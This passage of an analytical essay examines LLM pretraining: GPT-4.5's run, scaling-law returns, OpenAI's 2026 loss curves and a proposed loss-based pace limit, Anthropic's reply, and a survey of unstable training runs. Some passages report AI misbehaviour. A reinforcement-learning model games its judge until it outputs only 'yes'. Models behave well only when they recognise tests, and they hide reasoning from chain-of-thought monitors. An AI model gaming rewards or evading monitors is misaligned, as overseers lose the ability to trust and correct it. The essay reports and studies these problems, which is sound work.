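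This makes the episode unlike most of the failures in PaLM or DeepSeek-V4. Scale exposed the fault but did not cause it, and the fault had little to do with how the model learned. Once the engineers found it, they could explain it completely and remove it with a small correction.

### What the extra compute bought

The team said the loss behaved as their scaling laws had predicted. In *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025), OpenAI described more natural conversation, broader knowledge and a better grasp of what users want, and said it expected fewer invented facts. Altman said people liked the model much more than OpenAI had anticipated. The team said a small improvement in test loss gave the model more common sense and a better feeling for context.

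These are the impressions of the company that made the model, and the gains were less impressive on tasks with checkable answers. *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 Goes Big* reports that GPT-4.5 solved 38% of the programming problems in SWE-bench Verified, compared with 30.7% for the much cheaper GPT-4o. Josh You, an analyst at the research organisation Epoch AI, told Transformer he believed that OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from its competitor Anthropic. That is an outsider's opinion, but coding was commercially important, and a smaller rival that did it better would have been a serious disappointment.

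GPT-4.5's price made the comparison worse. Fortune (2025) reported that developers using OpenAI's API paid 15 to 30 times as much for it as for GPT-4o, and that OpenAI had not decided whether to keep offering it there. OpenAI also wrote in its paper on GPT-4.5 that it was "not a frontier model", meaning that it was not at the leading edge of capability. The company deleted the line within hours, and Fortune could not establish why.

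The run apparently succeeded as a training experiment, since the loss matched the team's expectations and they finished a run that had looked as if it would take two years. GPT-4.5 was much harder to justify as a product. A scaling law predicts the loss, but not how much customers will pay for a lower loss or what a competitor will achieve in the meantime by other methods.

### Had the returns to pretraining fallen?

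Many observers took GPT-4.5 as a sign that pretraining had reached its limits. Axios' *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 could be the last of its kind* (2025) listed enormous costs, a shortage of good data and diminishing returns as obstacles to building bigger models. Lockwood called the model "a nail in the coffin for scaling laws". On the day of the release, however, Kantrowitz's *OpenAI Chief Research Officer Mark Chen* (2025) quoted Chen as saying that the model was proof that OpenAI could continue to scale.

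Part of this disagreement comes from the word "returns". Scaling laws have always described diminishing returns, since each further reduction in loss takes several times as much compute as the last. GPT-4.5 could have followed its scaling law exactly and still been a poor investment. Showing that the law had failed would require a loss clearly above the forecast, and the team reported no such gap.

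The shortage of data is a more specific reason for returns to fall. The team said that compute had been the main limit on OpenAI's models until GPT-4, but that some kinds of data had become the limit for GPT-4.5. Hoffmann and colleagues' formula has separate terms for model size and the amount of text, so it can predict the loss when only one of them grows. The table starts from a model like Chinchilla and uses the corrected constants to calculate the reducible part of the loss, in nats.

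| Compute, relative to Chinchilla | Model and text both grow | Only the model grows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.157 | 0.157 |
| 10 | 0.104 | 0.112 |
| 100 | 0.069 | 0.092 |
| 1,000 | 0.046 | 0.083 |

With a fixed amount of text, the first tenfold increase removes 29% of the reducible loss instead of 34%, the second 18% and the third 10%. Both columns follow the same scaling law, so a developer's returns can fall even while the law holds. OpenAI's situation was less severe than the case in the right-hand column, because it was short of only some kinds of data. The team responded by looking for algorithms that learn more from the same text, and expected gains of 10% or 20% at a time to add up, as small gains in compute efficiency had before.

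tmychow, in *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, tested the claim of falling returns on benchmark scores. Meta released eight text-only Llama 3 models within eight months of 2024, ranging from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. Since Meta's methods presumably changed little in that time, the differences between the models show roughly what extra compute buys. Extended to ten times GPT-4's compute, the trend predicted a score that GPT-4.5 matched or exceeded.

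This counts against a sudden collapse in returns, but the comparison favours GPT-4.5. OpenAI finished it about two years after GPT-4 and must have improved its data and algorithms by then, so not all of its lead over GPT-4 came from compute. Without those improvements, the model might fall below the trend. The extrapolation also applies a pattern from one company's models to another's.

### A shortage of chips and a cheaper alternative

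The other explanation is that developers paused the growth of pretraining because they lacked chips and had found cheaper ways to improve their models. The main evidence is GPT-5, which followed in the summer of 2025. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that it was the first GPT model to use less training compute than its predecessor. The exact amounts are uncertain, but Epoch AI considers a decrease very likely. It attributes the decrease to OpenAI using a smaller model and doing more post-training, the stages after pretraining. These include reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training reinforces the successful attempts.

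For a while, reinforcement learning gave improvements similar to those from a larger pretraining run at a tiny fraction of the cost. That was a good reason to postpone the larger run even if it would have worked. Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former chief research officer, wrote that pretraining was "just waiting for reasoning to catch up". He expected the easy gains from reasoning to run out, after which each further gain would require several times more compute, as it does in pretraining.

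OpenAI was short of chips. By You's estimate, it had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025. A pretraining run of 10²⁷ operations, the size that Transformer says would have kept GPT-5 on the old trend, would have taken at least 200,000 of them and probably more. OpenAI would have had to commit around half its chips for three months while also needing chips to serve its users. Epoch AI reports from media accounts that most of the company's compute in 2024 went to experiments, and a huge run would have displaced many of those too.

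The earlier pace was also hard for any company to sustain. A hundredfold increase every two years requires capacity to grow tenfold each year. Even a hundredfold increase every three years requires it to grow almost fivefold each year, because 4.6³ is about 100. You's view was that this slower pace might be feasible and that new runs of 10²⁷ operations were unlikely before 2027.

The Transformer article relies heavily on Epoch AI's analysis, and its author discloses having copy-edited that analysis, so the two are not independent sources. Both also infer OpenAI's reasons from outside the company. Still, their explanation accounts for GPT-5's size without assuming that anything went wrong in training, and it implies that pretraining should grow again once developers have more chips and post-training has become expensive.

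The two explanations are more compatible than headlines in 2025 suggested. Developers choose the investment with the best return, so they can shift money away from pretraining because its returns have fallen or because another method's returns have risen. Both probably happened. Data had become scarcer, which lowered the value of another tenfold increase in pretraining compute, and reinforcement learning offered more for the same money. GPT-5's size alone is not enough to determine how much each change mattered, because either would have led OpenAI to train a smaller model.

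### Did OpenAI complete another full-scale run?

SemiAnalysis has made a stronger claim, that OpenAI completed no successful full-scale pretraining run for a new frontier model after GPT-4o, which came out in May 2024. The claim is disputed and, taken literally, seems to be wrong, because OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4.5, released it nine months after GPT-4o and called it the company's largest model.

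The claim could be true in a narrower sense, since "successful" might mean that the run produced a model OpenAI could offer widely and build on. GPT-4.5 was a research preview with a very high price and an uncertain future, and GPT-5 was probably built on a smaller model. GPT-4.5 also might not count as a "frontier" model, and OpenAI said it wasn't one in a sentence it later deleted.

SemiAnalysis's claim might instead cover only runs that began after GPT-4o's release. If the GPT-4.5 project started in about the spring of 2023 and preparation took a year, its pretraining began around when GPT-4o came out. SemiAnalysis would then be describing what OpenAI did after starting that run, so GPT-4.5 would not contradict the claim.

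The most serious interpretation of the claim is that OpenAI attempted other large runs and they failed. No public record confirms this. GPT-5's lower compute is equally consistent with failed runs and with a deliberate choice, and Epoch AI describes good reasons for OpenAI to make that choice. Even if OpenAI did abandon a run, instability need not have been the cause. A developer might stop a stable run because early tests suggest the model won't be worth its price, or because another team needs the chips.

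## The loss curves of 2026 and the proposal to limit pretraining by them

After GPT-4.5, outsiders had to judge from prices, benchmark scores and rumours whether OpenAI's pretraining had stalled. On 22 November 2026, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published better evidence in a post on its website, plotting the pretraining loss of 13 models, starting with GPT-3.5. Apart from a dip for GPT-4.5, the loss barely changed from GPT-4 in 2023 to the end of 2025, then fell steeply. Pachocki proposed that developers agree not to go below certain losses until they could monitor their models better. Anthropic replied on 4 December with its own loss curve and argued that loss was a poor basis for a limit.

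### What OpenAI measured

OpenAI tested base models, which have been through pretraining but no later stages such as reinforcement learning. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, the test text was a fixed snapshot of OpenAI's own code, kept out of the training data. OpenAI reports a loss, or log-perplexity, of about 0.99 nats for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for its recent models.

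The loss is an average of −ln p, so exp(−loss) is the typical probability (the geometric mean) that a model assigned to the correct next token. This was 37% for GPT-3.5, 40% for GPT-4 and 47% for a recent model with a loss of about 0.76. These losses are far below the 1.97 nats that the corrected Chinchilla formula gives for a model like Chinchilla, probably in part because code is more repetitive than most writing.

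The models' abilities changed much more. GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation and became the basis of the original ChatGPT. GPT-4 could use step-by-step reasoning well, which led OpenAI to train later models to reason. Pachocki reports "transformative capabilities" in fields such as cybersecurity and mathematics for models with a loss below 0.8. OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematical problems for more than a year, and the groundbreaking results began with the model that had a loss of 0.76.

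Pachocki writes that it was "not at all clear a priori" that these abilities would appear at those losses. He expects more abilities to appear between 0.70 and 0.68, but he doesn't know what they will be and says OpenAI may not be testing for them today.

It is less clear that lower loss caused each new ability. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, believes Pachocki's account of the mathematics but asks how much of the correlation arises because everything about the models improves over time. OpenAI matched abilities to losses after the fact, so the list gives developers no rule for predicting what a model with a loss of 0.70 will be able to do.

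### A break in February 2026

METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, analysed the curve two days after OpenAI published it. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) plots the losses against the models' release dates and fits two straight lines. Until February 2026, the loss fell by about 0.022 nats a year. After that, it fell by about 0.156 nats a year, 7.1 times as fast. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the earlier rate and less than five months at the later one.

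Cotra and colleagues left an unreleased internal model out of the fit, and they discuss what further data would help interpret the change. Their first line averages over a very uneven period. The loss fell by about 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, as much as the line falls in three and a half years, and then progress almost stopped. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on Anthropic's reply, gives losses of about 0.904 for GPT-4o and o1, 0.902 for o3 and 0.876 for GPT-4.5. According to thezvi, GPT-5.2 was still close to GPT-4 almost three years later. Starting the line at GPT-4 would have made it flatter and the contrast with 2026 even greater.

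The 13 models also provide fewer than 13 independent points. GPT-4o and o1 have nearly the same loss, probably because OpenAI built them on the same or very similar base models. Release dates add some error too, since a company can release a model many months after pretraining it. The steep line covers less than ten months, so one or two delayed releases could change its slope considerably.

### Could the measurement have produced the break?

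The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of the curve might be a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz, who reports Ord's concern, doubts that it is one but considers it possible, and notes that OpenAI admits the amount of held-out text is small. A small sample matters less when every model is tested on the same text, because an unusually easy sample would lower every model's loss.

A leak of test code into the newest models' training data would be more serious. But to explain the whole fall from about 0.90 to 0.76, about 16% of the test set would have had to leak, even if the models predicted every leaked token perfectly.

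As a partial check, Microsoft tested its own MAI-2 Base model on the same code, with OpenAI's permission and the same tokenizer (the program that divides text into tokens). The loss was 0.819, far below GPT-4.5's and close to that of the base model for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Microsoft presumably did not train on OpenAI's private code, so a model can apparently reach such a loss without a leak. However, this is only one result, and Microsoft reported it itself.

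The tokenizer may also have created an artefact in the plot. OpenAI switched to one with a larger vocabulary for GPT-4o, and thezvi mentions a concern that the plot may not correct for this. A larger vocabulary allows longer tokens, so each prediction covers more text and is harder on average.

Suppose a passage has 4,000 bytes and the old tokenizer divides it into 1,000 tokens. A model with a loss of 0.91 has a total loss of 910 nats. If the new tokenizer needs only 950 tokens, an equally good model would have a loss of 910/950, or 0.958. A new model that scored 0.904 would therefore be clearly better than the old one, although their losses look almost the same. Bits per byte avoids the problem by dividing the total by the length of the text:

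bits per byte = loss × tokens / (bytes × ln 2)

The old model would score 0.328 and the new one 0.310. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, suggested that developers might need this measure to compare models from different companies.

If OpenAI did not correct for the tokenizer change, the plot understates the earlier progress from GPT-4 to GPT-4o. But this would not explain the steep fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed its tokenizer again.

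### How much of the fall came from compute?

In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) cites OpenAI's curve in support of his title's claim, but says he would love to see the same plot with training compute on the horizontal axis. Without that axis, the curve shows that pretraining improved but not how much compute the improvement took. OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to "long term research and compute investments" and a smaller part to automation, though it says AI contributed meaningfully to the design of its most recent models. It does not say how much of the acceleration came from research and how much from compute.

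GPT-4.5 is a rough comparison because OpenAI planned it with ten times GPT-4's compute. Its loss was about 0.034 lower than GPT-4's, and some of that reduction must have come from two years of other improvements. At that rate, a fall from 0.90 to 0.76 would take more than four tenfold increases in compute, or over 10,000 times as much, which no company could have added by late 2026.

However, the estimate is very sensitive to the tokenizer. If the plot is uncorrected and the new tokenizer needs 5% fewer tokens, GPT-4.5's real gain was about 0.082, and the same fall would take only about 50 times the compute. The estimate also depends on the mix of training text. A model trained on more code would do better on OpenAI's test without extra compute, and Raschka gives the share of code in the training data as an example of where gains may still come from.

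GPT-5 probably used less compute than GPT-4.5, so a return to large runs could also have raised OpenAI's compute sharply. More compute therefore probably explains part of the fall in 2026, but even a fiftyfold increase would have been difficult in so short a time.

The evidence from Anthropic counts more clearly against compute as the explanation, although it concerns a different company and a different measure. The blog techtrenches.dev reports that METR investigated Anthropic from the inside between 12 August and 29 October 2026, and Mowshowitz quotes the findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It thought Anthropic's use of AI in its own research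 probably accounted for most of the acceleration, with significant uncertainty.

METR's statement is about a change in pace. Anthropic may have kept adding compute at the old rate, in which case compute still contributed to the total improvement. METR also based its estimate on benchmark scores, which reflect reinforcement learning as well as pretraining. Outsiders cannot examine the reasoning in full, because Anthropic redacted the report of about 100 pages, removing most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

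According to IT之家, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and the first author of the 2020 paper on scaling laws, disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ operations in training, and many used far less. That limit is about ten times the compute used to train DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but a tenth of the 10²⁷ operations that would have kept GPT-5 on OpenAI's earlier trend. Anthropic's models evidently improved quickly without runs of that size. But the figure is only an upper limit, and without comparable figures for 2025 it is not enough to tell how fast Anthropic's compute grew.

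### Better data or better models?

The improvements that did not come from compute could have come from better training text or better ways of building and training models. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tried to separate the two. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they picked a public collection of text and an open model recipe, which covered the architecture, optimizer and training settings. They then trained small models with combinations of these recipes and texts, using at most 10¹⁹ operations for each model.

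Patel and Han could not compare the models by loss, because the models had learned from different kinds of text, so they used ten fairly easy tests, most of them multiple-choice. Training on the better text of 2025 instead of the 2019 text reduced the compute needed to reach the same performance by a factor of 12.0, and better recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7.

The two gains were mostly independent of each other. Adding a separate effect for each recipe and each collection of text explained 88% of the variation in scores. If the gains multiply, together they are equivalent to about a 44-fold increase in compute over six years, or nearly a doubling every year.

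The result may not hold for large models. Training the K2-Horizon flagship took about 200,000 times as much compute as training the largest models in the study. Patel and Han suggest that careful selection helps small models most, because they have little capacity to spare. A large model needs far more text, so developers may have to repeat a heavily filtered collection dozens of times, which works worse than using a larger collection of lower average quality. The study also excluded synthetic text, which AI companies use widely, and it ended before the acceleration of 2026.

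The figure for recipes probably understates their value. Patel and Han argue that better models helped mainly by making larger amounts of compute usable, and they mention new placements of normalization layers and new ways to set the starting parameters. A change that prevents a large run from diverging may save no compute in a small run that wouldn't have diverged anyway. An experiment at 10¹⁹ operations would then show no benefit from the change, even if a frontier run depended on it.

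### The proposed limits

Pachocki worries that AI may soon speed up research on pretraining. He had watched OpenAI's models suddenly begin to solve open problems in mathematics, and he thinks a similar burst of advances in pretraining could conceivably come as soon as 2027. AI would also help with alignment and monitoring, but he doubts those fields could keep pace.

He therefore proposed shared limits "based on perplexity and other measurements". Developers would commit not to cross a limit until they reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. His example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which look for signs of misbehaviour in the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Once they reached it, developers could agree on the next limit.

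A limit on loss has a practical advantage over one based on benchmarks, since developers can measure loss throughout pretraining and use their scaling laws to estimate the final loss before a run begins. If the limit were 0.70 and the forecast were 0.69, a developer would know in advance that the run was likely to cross the limit. Quiet shortfalls like those described earlier would make such forecasts less reliable.

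Tenobrus, a METR staff member speaking in a personal capacity and quoted by thezvi, argued that loss was a much better basis for pacing than compute because efficiency gains seem to account for a large part of the acceleration. A limit on loss would not loosen as training became more efficient, whereas a fixed limit on compute set in 2019 would have allowed the equivalent of 44 times as much compute by 2025, if Patel and Han's numbers held at large scale.

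Agreeing on such a limit would be difficult. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) cites Reuters as reporting that the proposal does not specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it. Companies also use different training data and tokenizers, and they would need a shared test set that none of them had trained on. Microsoft could use OpenAI's code, but it had special access.

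Spacing the limits would be hard too. OpenAI expects that as the loss approaches its unknown floor, smaller reductions will bring larger gains in ability. If the floor were 0.60, going from 0.80 to 0.75 would remove a quarter of the remaining reducible loss, while going from 0.70 to 0.65 would remove half. Equally spaced limits could therefore allow very different increases in ability from one limit to the next.

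### Anthropic's reply

Mowshowitz had expected that securities law might keep Anthropic from publishing its training losses until 14 December, because the company had just listed its shares. Anthropic published them on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. He agrees that developers must avoid recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, without human oversight. But he argues that loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

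The main problem is that reinforcement learning can make a model much more capable without changing its pretraining loss. Anthropic's curve falls over time, like OpenAI's, but Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have almost the same loss. Their scores still rose from 130 to 133 and then 140 on AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. IT之家 reports a similar pattern in Kaplan's figures for OpenAI's models.

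| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. This is a strong argument against using loss alone, but Pachocki had also asked for other measurements and had listed reasoning as something loss does not capture.

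The figures also show that pretraining matters. GPT-4.5 did not have the reasoning training of o1 and o3, so it is fairer to compare it with GPT-4o, which it beat by ten points. It might have overtaken o3 with the same reasoning training.

The disagreement is partly about what a limit is for. Pachocki sees reinforcement learning as a way to draw out abilities that pretraining created, so he wants to limit the base model before anyone knows what it can do. Kaplan's examples concern the abilities of finished models. A developer worried about abilities that haven't been drawn out yet has reason to watch the loss, but a regulator deciding whether a model is dangerous would learn more from testing it once its training is finished.

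Kaplan also warns that loss would be easy to manipulate once it became a target. For example, a developer could reduce the share of code in the training data, which would keep the loss on a code test high while the model improved at everything else. Or it could stop pretraining just above the limit and continue training the model but call it something other than pretraining. OpenAI acknowledges that new algorithms can blur the distinction between training phases.

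His remaining objection is that a limit on pretraining could push developers towards riskier training. If they could not improve the base model, they would have more reason to rely on reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning with flawed scoring can teach a model to chase the score or develop goals its developers did not intend.

Recent results from Anthropic are consistent with this concern. On its automated measure of misaligned behaviour, Haiku 5.5 scored 3.19, Sonnet 5.5 scored 3.10, Opus 5.5 scored 2.79 and Fable 5.2 scored 2.67, so the models with more pretraining behaved better. But Kaplan cautions that models have become better at recognizing tests, and some may behave well only because they recognize the test. The comparison also does not show what would happen if a company held pretraining fixed and added more reinforcement learning.

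Kaplan would combine several measures instead of setting a single threshold on loss. Developers would use benchmarks such as Epoch AI's index after training, test directly whether models can evade monitoring, and track how much AI speeds up their research. External auditors would work inside the companies. Developers would also wait before using a new frontier model to build its successor.

These measures are closer to the dangers that both companies describe, but benchmarks become useless as models approach perfect scores, which is one reason Pachocki prefers loss. Most of the measures also apply only once a model exists, so they would not stop a developer from pretraining one with unexpected abilities.

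The two companies are closer on monitoring. Kaplan accepts that stronger base models can do more reasoning without writing it down, and reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 is better than earlier models at controlling its written reasoning when asked to. He still thinks monitoring models can help detect specific misbehaviour, such as escaping from a restricted environment or tampering with an evaluation, if they improve in proportion.

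### Anthropic's delayed run

Anthropic had by then announced a delay to its own pretraining. In an essay of 30 November quoted by techtrenches.dev, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had postponed the start of its next run "by at least six weeks, from November to January". The stated purpose was to protect the model's parameters better against theft and to improve its alignment work. Anthropic would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making later models more capable, but work on safety, security and alignment would be exempt.

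Anthropic had already partly disclosed the delay in its prospectus, filed on 26 October before its shares went on sale. The company wrote that it had recently chosen to postpone pretraining a new base model "for more than a month" to protect against theft, and it listed the delay among the risks to investors. According to thezvi, the prospectus also said that the call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines".

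The blog's author, a critic of Anthropic, objects that outsiders cannot verify the delay. They did not see the original schedule and will not see the run begin, and Anthropic alone decides when its preparations are good enough. Outsiders cannot verify the 14-day wait either, because Anthropic has not said that anyone will check or publish which jobs use the new model. The author still believes the company did change its schedule, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

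That is a reasonable argument that a delay took place, but it does little to confirm the delay's length or cause. A company might also postpone a run because its chips are late or its trial runs are unstable. Nothing published suggests that either happened at Anthropic, but the public record would look much the same if it had. An auditor with access to the company's planning documents and job logs could check the original and new dates and the results of any trials in between.

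## What extra compute did in each case, and what that implies about control

A limit on pretraining is useful only if developers can control their runs well enough to stay within it. Publicly documented runs provide mixed evidence that they can. The table lists eight such runs, including the small GPT-2 models that failed in BF16 for reasons Qiu and Yao explained.

| Run | Symptom | Was the cause found, and when? | Remedy | What extra compute paid for |
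|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-175B (2021–22) | Repeated divergence | A theory, about 15 months after the run | Earlier checkpoints, lower learning rate | Repeated steps, early runs with a bug |
| PaLM (2022) | About 20 loss spikes | Not fully; a replay ruled out bad data alone | Earlier checkpoints, skipped batches | Repeated steps |
| GPT-2 in BF16 | Late divergence | Yes, after more than two years | Small change to the attention software | Slower standard attention |
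| GPT-4.5 (released 2025) | Crashes, slow progress | Yes, during the run | Correction to one line of code | Large trials, repeated steps |
| Marin 32B (2025) | Spikes, then a lasting rise in loss | No | QK norm, added mid-run | Catching up after the change |
| Kimi K2 (2025) | Runaway attention logits in a trial | Located before the main run; their origin is still a hypothesis | QK-Clip | Trials |
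| DeepSeek-V4 (2026) | Recurring spikes | Traced to outliers in the MoE layers, but not fully explained | Anticipatory Routing, clamping | Repeated steps, an extra prediction pass |
| K2-Horizon flagship (2026) | Spikes, repeated failure from one checkpoint | No | Deeper rollbacks | Repeated steps |

Only the GPT-2 and GPT-4.5 failures have a complete explanation. Both were caused by software faults, so someone could change one operation and see the failure disappear. When the fault was in how a model was learning, the developers at best located it. Extra compute let developers make more attempts, but it did not fix any of these runs by itself. The attempt that worked usually started from a different checkpoint, used different settings or ran corrected code.

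### Five uses of extra compute

Repeating lost steps usually adds little to a run's compute. Suppose a run needs 100,000 steps and its developers roll back 20 times, discarding 500 steps each time. They repeat 10,000 steps, which adds 10% to the compute. By the corrected Chinchilla formula, a Chinchilla-sized run with 10% less compute would end with a loss only about 0.003 nats higher.

The cost climbs steeply when rollbacks become frequent, because the repeated steps can fail too. If a run rolls back once every f steps on average and discards d steps each time, then

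total steps = planned steps × f / (f − d)

In the example, f is 5,500. With a rollback every 1,000 steps, the run would take twice as many steps as planned. With one every 600 steps, it would take six times as many, and with one every 500, it would never finish. The K2-Horizon flagship rolled back only about once every 12,000 steps. Near the end of phase 1, however, it got stuck in this way at the step 199,500 checkpoint and then at the step 200,500 checkpoint, and each time it needed a deeper rollback to make progress again.

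Developers can also spend extra compute on safer settings that slow down training. A safeguard that prevents a run from losing 10% of its steps is worth using if it slows training by less than 10%. Correcting the attention gradients slowed training by 4.7% for Chen, Dong and colleagues, so it would meet this condition. FP32 attention slowed their training by 33%, so it would be worth using only if the alternative were worse, such as a chance of more than one in three of having to repeat the whole run. DeepSeek limited the slowdown by switching on Anticipatory Routing only after a spike began, but this works only for failures that show in the loss.

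Trial runs can use far more compute than rollbacks. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a mixture-of-experts model from the Russian company Yandex that has 80 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active per token. To measure how much their new text, architecture and hyperparameters each contributed, its developers trained four configurations from scratch on 2 trillion tokens each. The four runs used 8 trillion tokens in total, 46% as many as the main pretraining stage. The average test score rose from 63.0 to 67.0 with the new text, to 68.6 with the new text and architecture, and to 69.1 with all three changes.

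Trials that use less compute give noisier results. The *K2-Horizon* developers had planned batches of 67 million tokens for the flagship, then tested scaled-down versions of that batch size on three small models. Halving the batch lowered the final training loss by between 2.7% and 5.1%. On held-out text, the gain was only 1.1% and 0.4% for two of the models, and the third did slightly worse. The developers halved the flagship's batch anyway. That may well have been the right choice, but the flagship run took 2.1 × 10²⁴ operations, and their evidence came from three small models whose held-out results did not quite agree.

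A developer whose loss ends up too high can train for longer. This works for small shortfalls and becomes hopeless surprisingly quickly. In the corrected formula, a Chinchilla-sized model has 0.075 nats of loss from having seen a finite amount of text, and more text can reduce only that part. If some fault has added a fixed amount to the loss, making up for it would take:

| Shortfall (nats) | Text needed, relative to the original run |
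|---|---|
| 0.02 | 2.3 times |
| 0.05 | 20 times |
| 0.08 | No amount is enough |

A model can recover from some faults. When Marin's developers added QK norm to their damaged model, it caught up in about 200 steps.

The remaining option is to start again, which discards all the compute used so far. A developer who restarts 90% of the way through uses the compute of 1.9 runs in total. Restarting may be necessary when the design is at fault or when every saved checkpoint is already damaged. In Su and colleagues' small network, switching to FP32 about 600 steps before the divergence prevented it, but switching ten steps before did not.

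### Failures that more compute cannot outlast

Extra compute can get a run past rare spikes, because the run makes progress between them and a second attempt often succeeds. It can also average out random errors in the gradient. But a bigger batch doesn't reduce a bias that all the examples share, and a longer run gives that bias more time to damage training. Chen, Dong and colleagues' run with uncorrected BF16 attention looked healthy for 25 billion tokens and failed in the next 25 billion.

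Compute also can't make up for a wrong objective. A reader gave an example from reinforcement learning in a comment on *ai as a science and three obstacles to alignment strategies*, an essay by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The reader was training a language model and used a second model to judge its output. The judge answered a yes-or-no question about each text, and a yes counted as a reward. Since language models tend to repeat words they have just read, a text containing "yes" made the judge more likely to answer yes.

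The trained model first became slightly more agreeable. Then it began its sentences with an affirmation, and finally it wrote only the word "yes". A standard penalty for diverging too far from the original model did not prevent this. The optimizer worked correctly throughout, and every additional step made the model worse. Stopping early would have left some of the unwanted behavior in place. Averaging the model's parameters with those of the original worked better, apparently undoing more of the damage than of the useful training.

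Next-token prediction is harder to exploit as a training objective than a judge's approval, but routing that leaks information about later tokens would allow similar exploitation in pretraining.

### Is there a short list of causes?

In his May 2026 notes, Dwarkesh Patel asks whether pretraining runs fail from perhaps five causes, and would go smoothly once a developer had dealt with them, or whether new causes will appear at each scale. An unnamed person he had been talking to expected new ones, and said that there are many ways to go wrong even within numerical precision.

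The best argument for limiting only a short list of quantities is that instability keeps appearing in the same places. Attention logits grew out of control in a large image model, in Wortsman and colleagues' small language models and in Moonshot's trial. The Yandex developers saw a sharp loss spike in a preliminary run, along with rapid growth in the outputs of the matrix that produces each expert's final result. *DeepSeek-V4* traces its spikes to outliers in the same kind of layer. Limiting the attention logits, the output logits and the values inside each expert protects a run against many causes of instability, including some that nobody has worked out. The Kimi K2 and Step 3.5 Flash runs had only one reported loss spike between them, which shows how smoothly a large run can go.

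Developers have also become better at choosing settings. The K2-Horizon developers found in small dense models that the best learning rate is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of active parameters. In all six of their models, the learning rate times the square root of active parameters in billions was between 0.00068 and 0.00086. For OPT-175B, the same calculation gives about 0.0016, so a developer following the rule today would have started that run at about half the learning rate. Meta's 66-billion-parameter model was at 0.00065, just below the range. The rule comes from different models trained with much larger batches, so it does not prove that OPT-175B's learning rate was too high.

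The rule is much less useful for predicting instability. K2-Horizon's 7B model, well inside the range, needed 43 rollbacks, while the 32B model, near the top of the range, needed 13.

The best argument for the other answer is that developers rarely scale up a fixed design. They keep adding components that save compute, and the new components fail in new ways. Mixtures of experts brought routing problems. FlashAttention made attention faster but introduced rounding errors that standard attention had avoided. Muon let models learn more from the same compute but made attention logits explode. Adam also fits this pattern. Dividing by the typical size of the gradient fixed the problem of layers with tiny gradients hardly learning, but that division is now a leading suspected cause of loss spikes.

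Researchers studying rounding have found several separate faults that need different repairs, which directly supports Patel's source. Qiu and Yao's repair worked in GPT-2 but made training stall in a larger model.

Size alone can also reveal new problems. The Yandex developers used the learning rate their own scaling law predicted, but their large model had an instability they had not seen in smaller ones. GPT-4.5's software bug was too rare to be noticed on a small cluster. A small model may also lack the capacity to exploit a leak of later tokens, in which case the problem would appear only in the full-sized model.

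The two answers are partly about different things, since instability does seem to appear in few places, while the list of mechanisms that can produce it is still growing. Limiting what happens in those places may be enough for a developer, but a limit helps only with a quantity that someone has thought to measure. To separate the effect of size from that of new components, a developer would have to train the same design at increasing scales, and none has published a series of such runs that reaches the size of these models.

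Developers may accept some instability even if they could avoid it, because the component that causes it can save more than the rollbacks cost. If a new component cuts the cost of training by 30% and rollbacks add 10% to that lower cost, the total still falls by 23%.

Even a short list could take a long time to complete. Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, also of MIRI, wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superintelligent AI would be disastrous. One of its online supplements, *"Obvious" Insights Take Time*, gives examples from early neural networks. Researchers long used the sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + e^−x), between layers. Its slope is never more than 0.25, so ten sigmoids in a row can shrink a gradient to less than a millionth of its size. Replacing negative numbers with zero and keeping positive ones unchanged avoids this, because the slope for positive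 numbers is 1. Another simple trick, dividing the random starting parameters by a suitable constant, came six decades after neural networks were first proposed.

Explanations have come faster in recent years. Qiu and Yao explained the GPT-2 failure a little over two years after developers first reported it. But GPT-2 is a small model that anyone could retrain, and the mechanism behind PaLM's spikes remains uncertain after four years.

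### From unexplained failures to a lack of control

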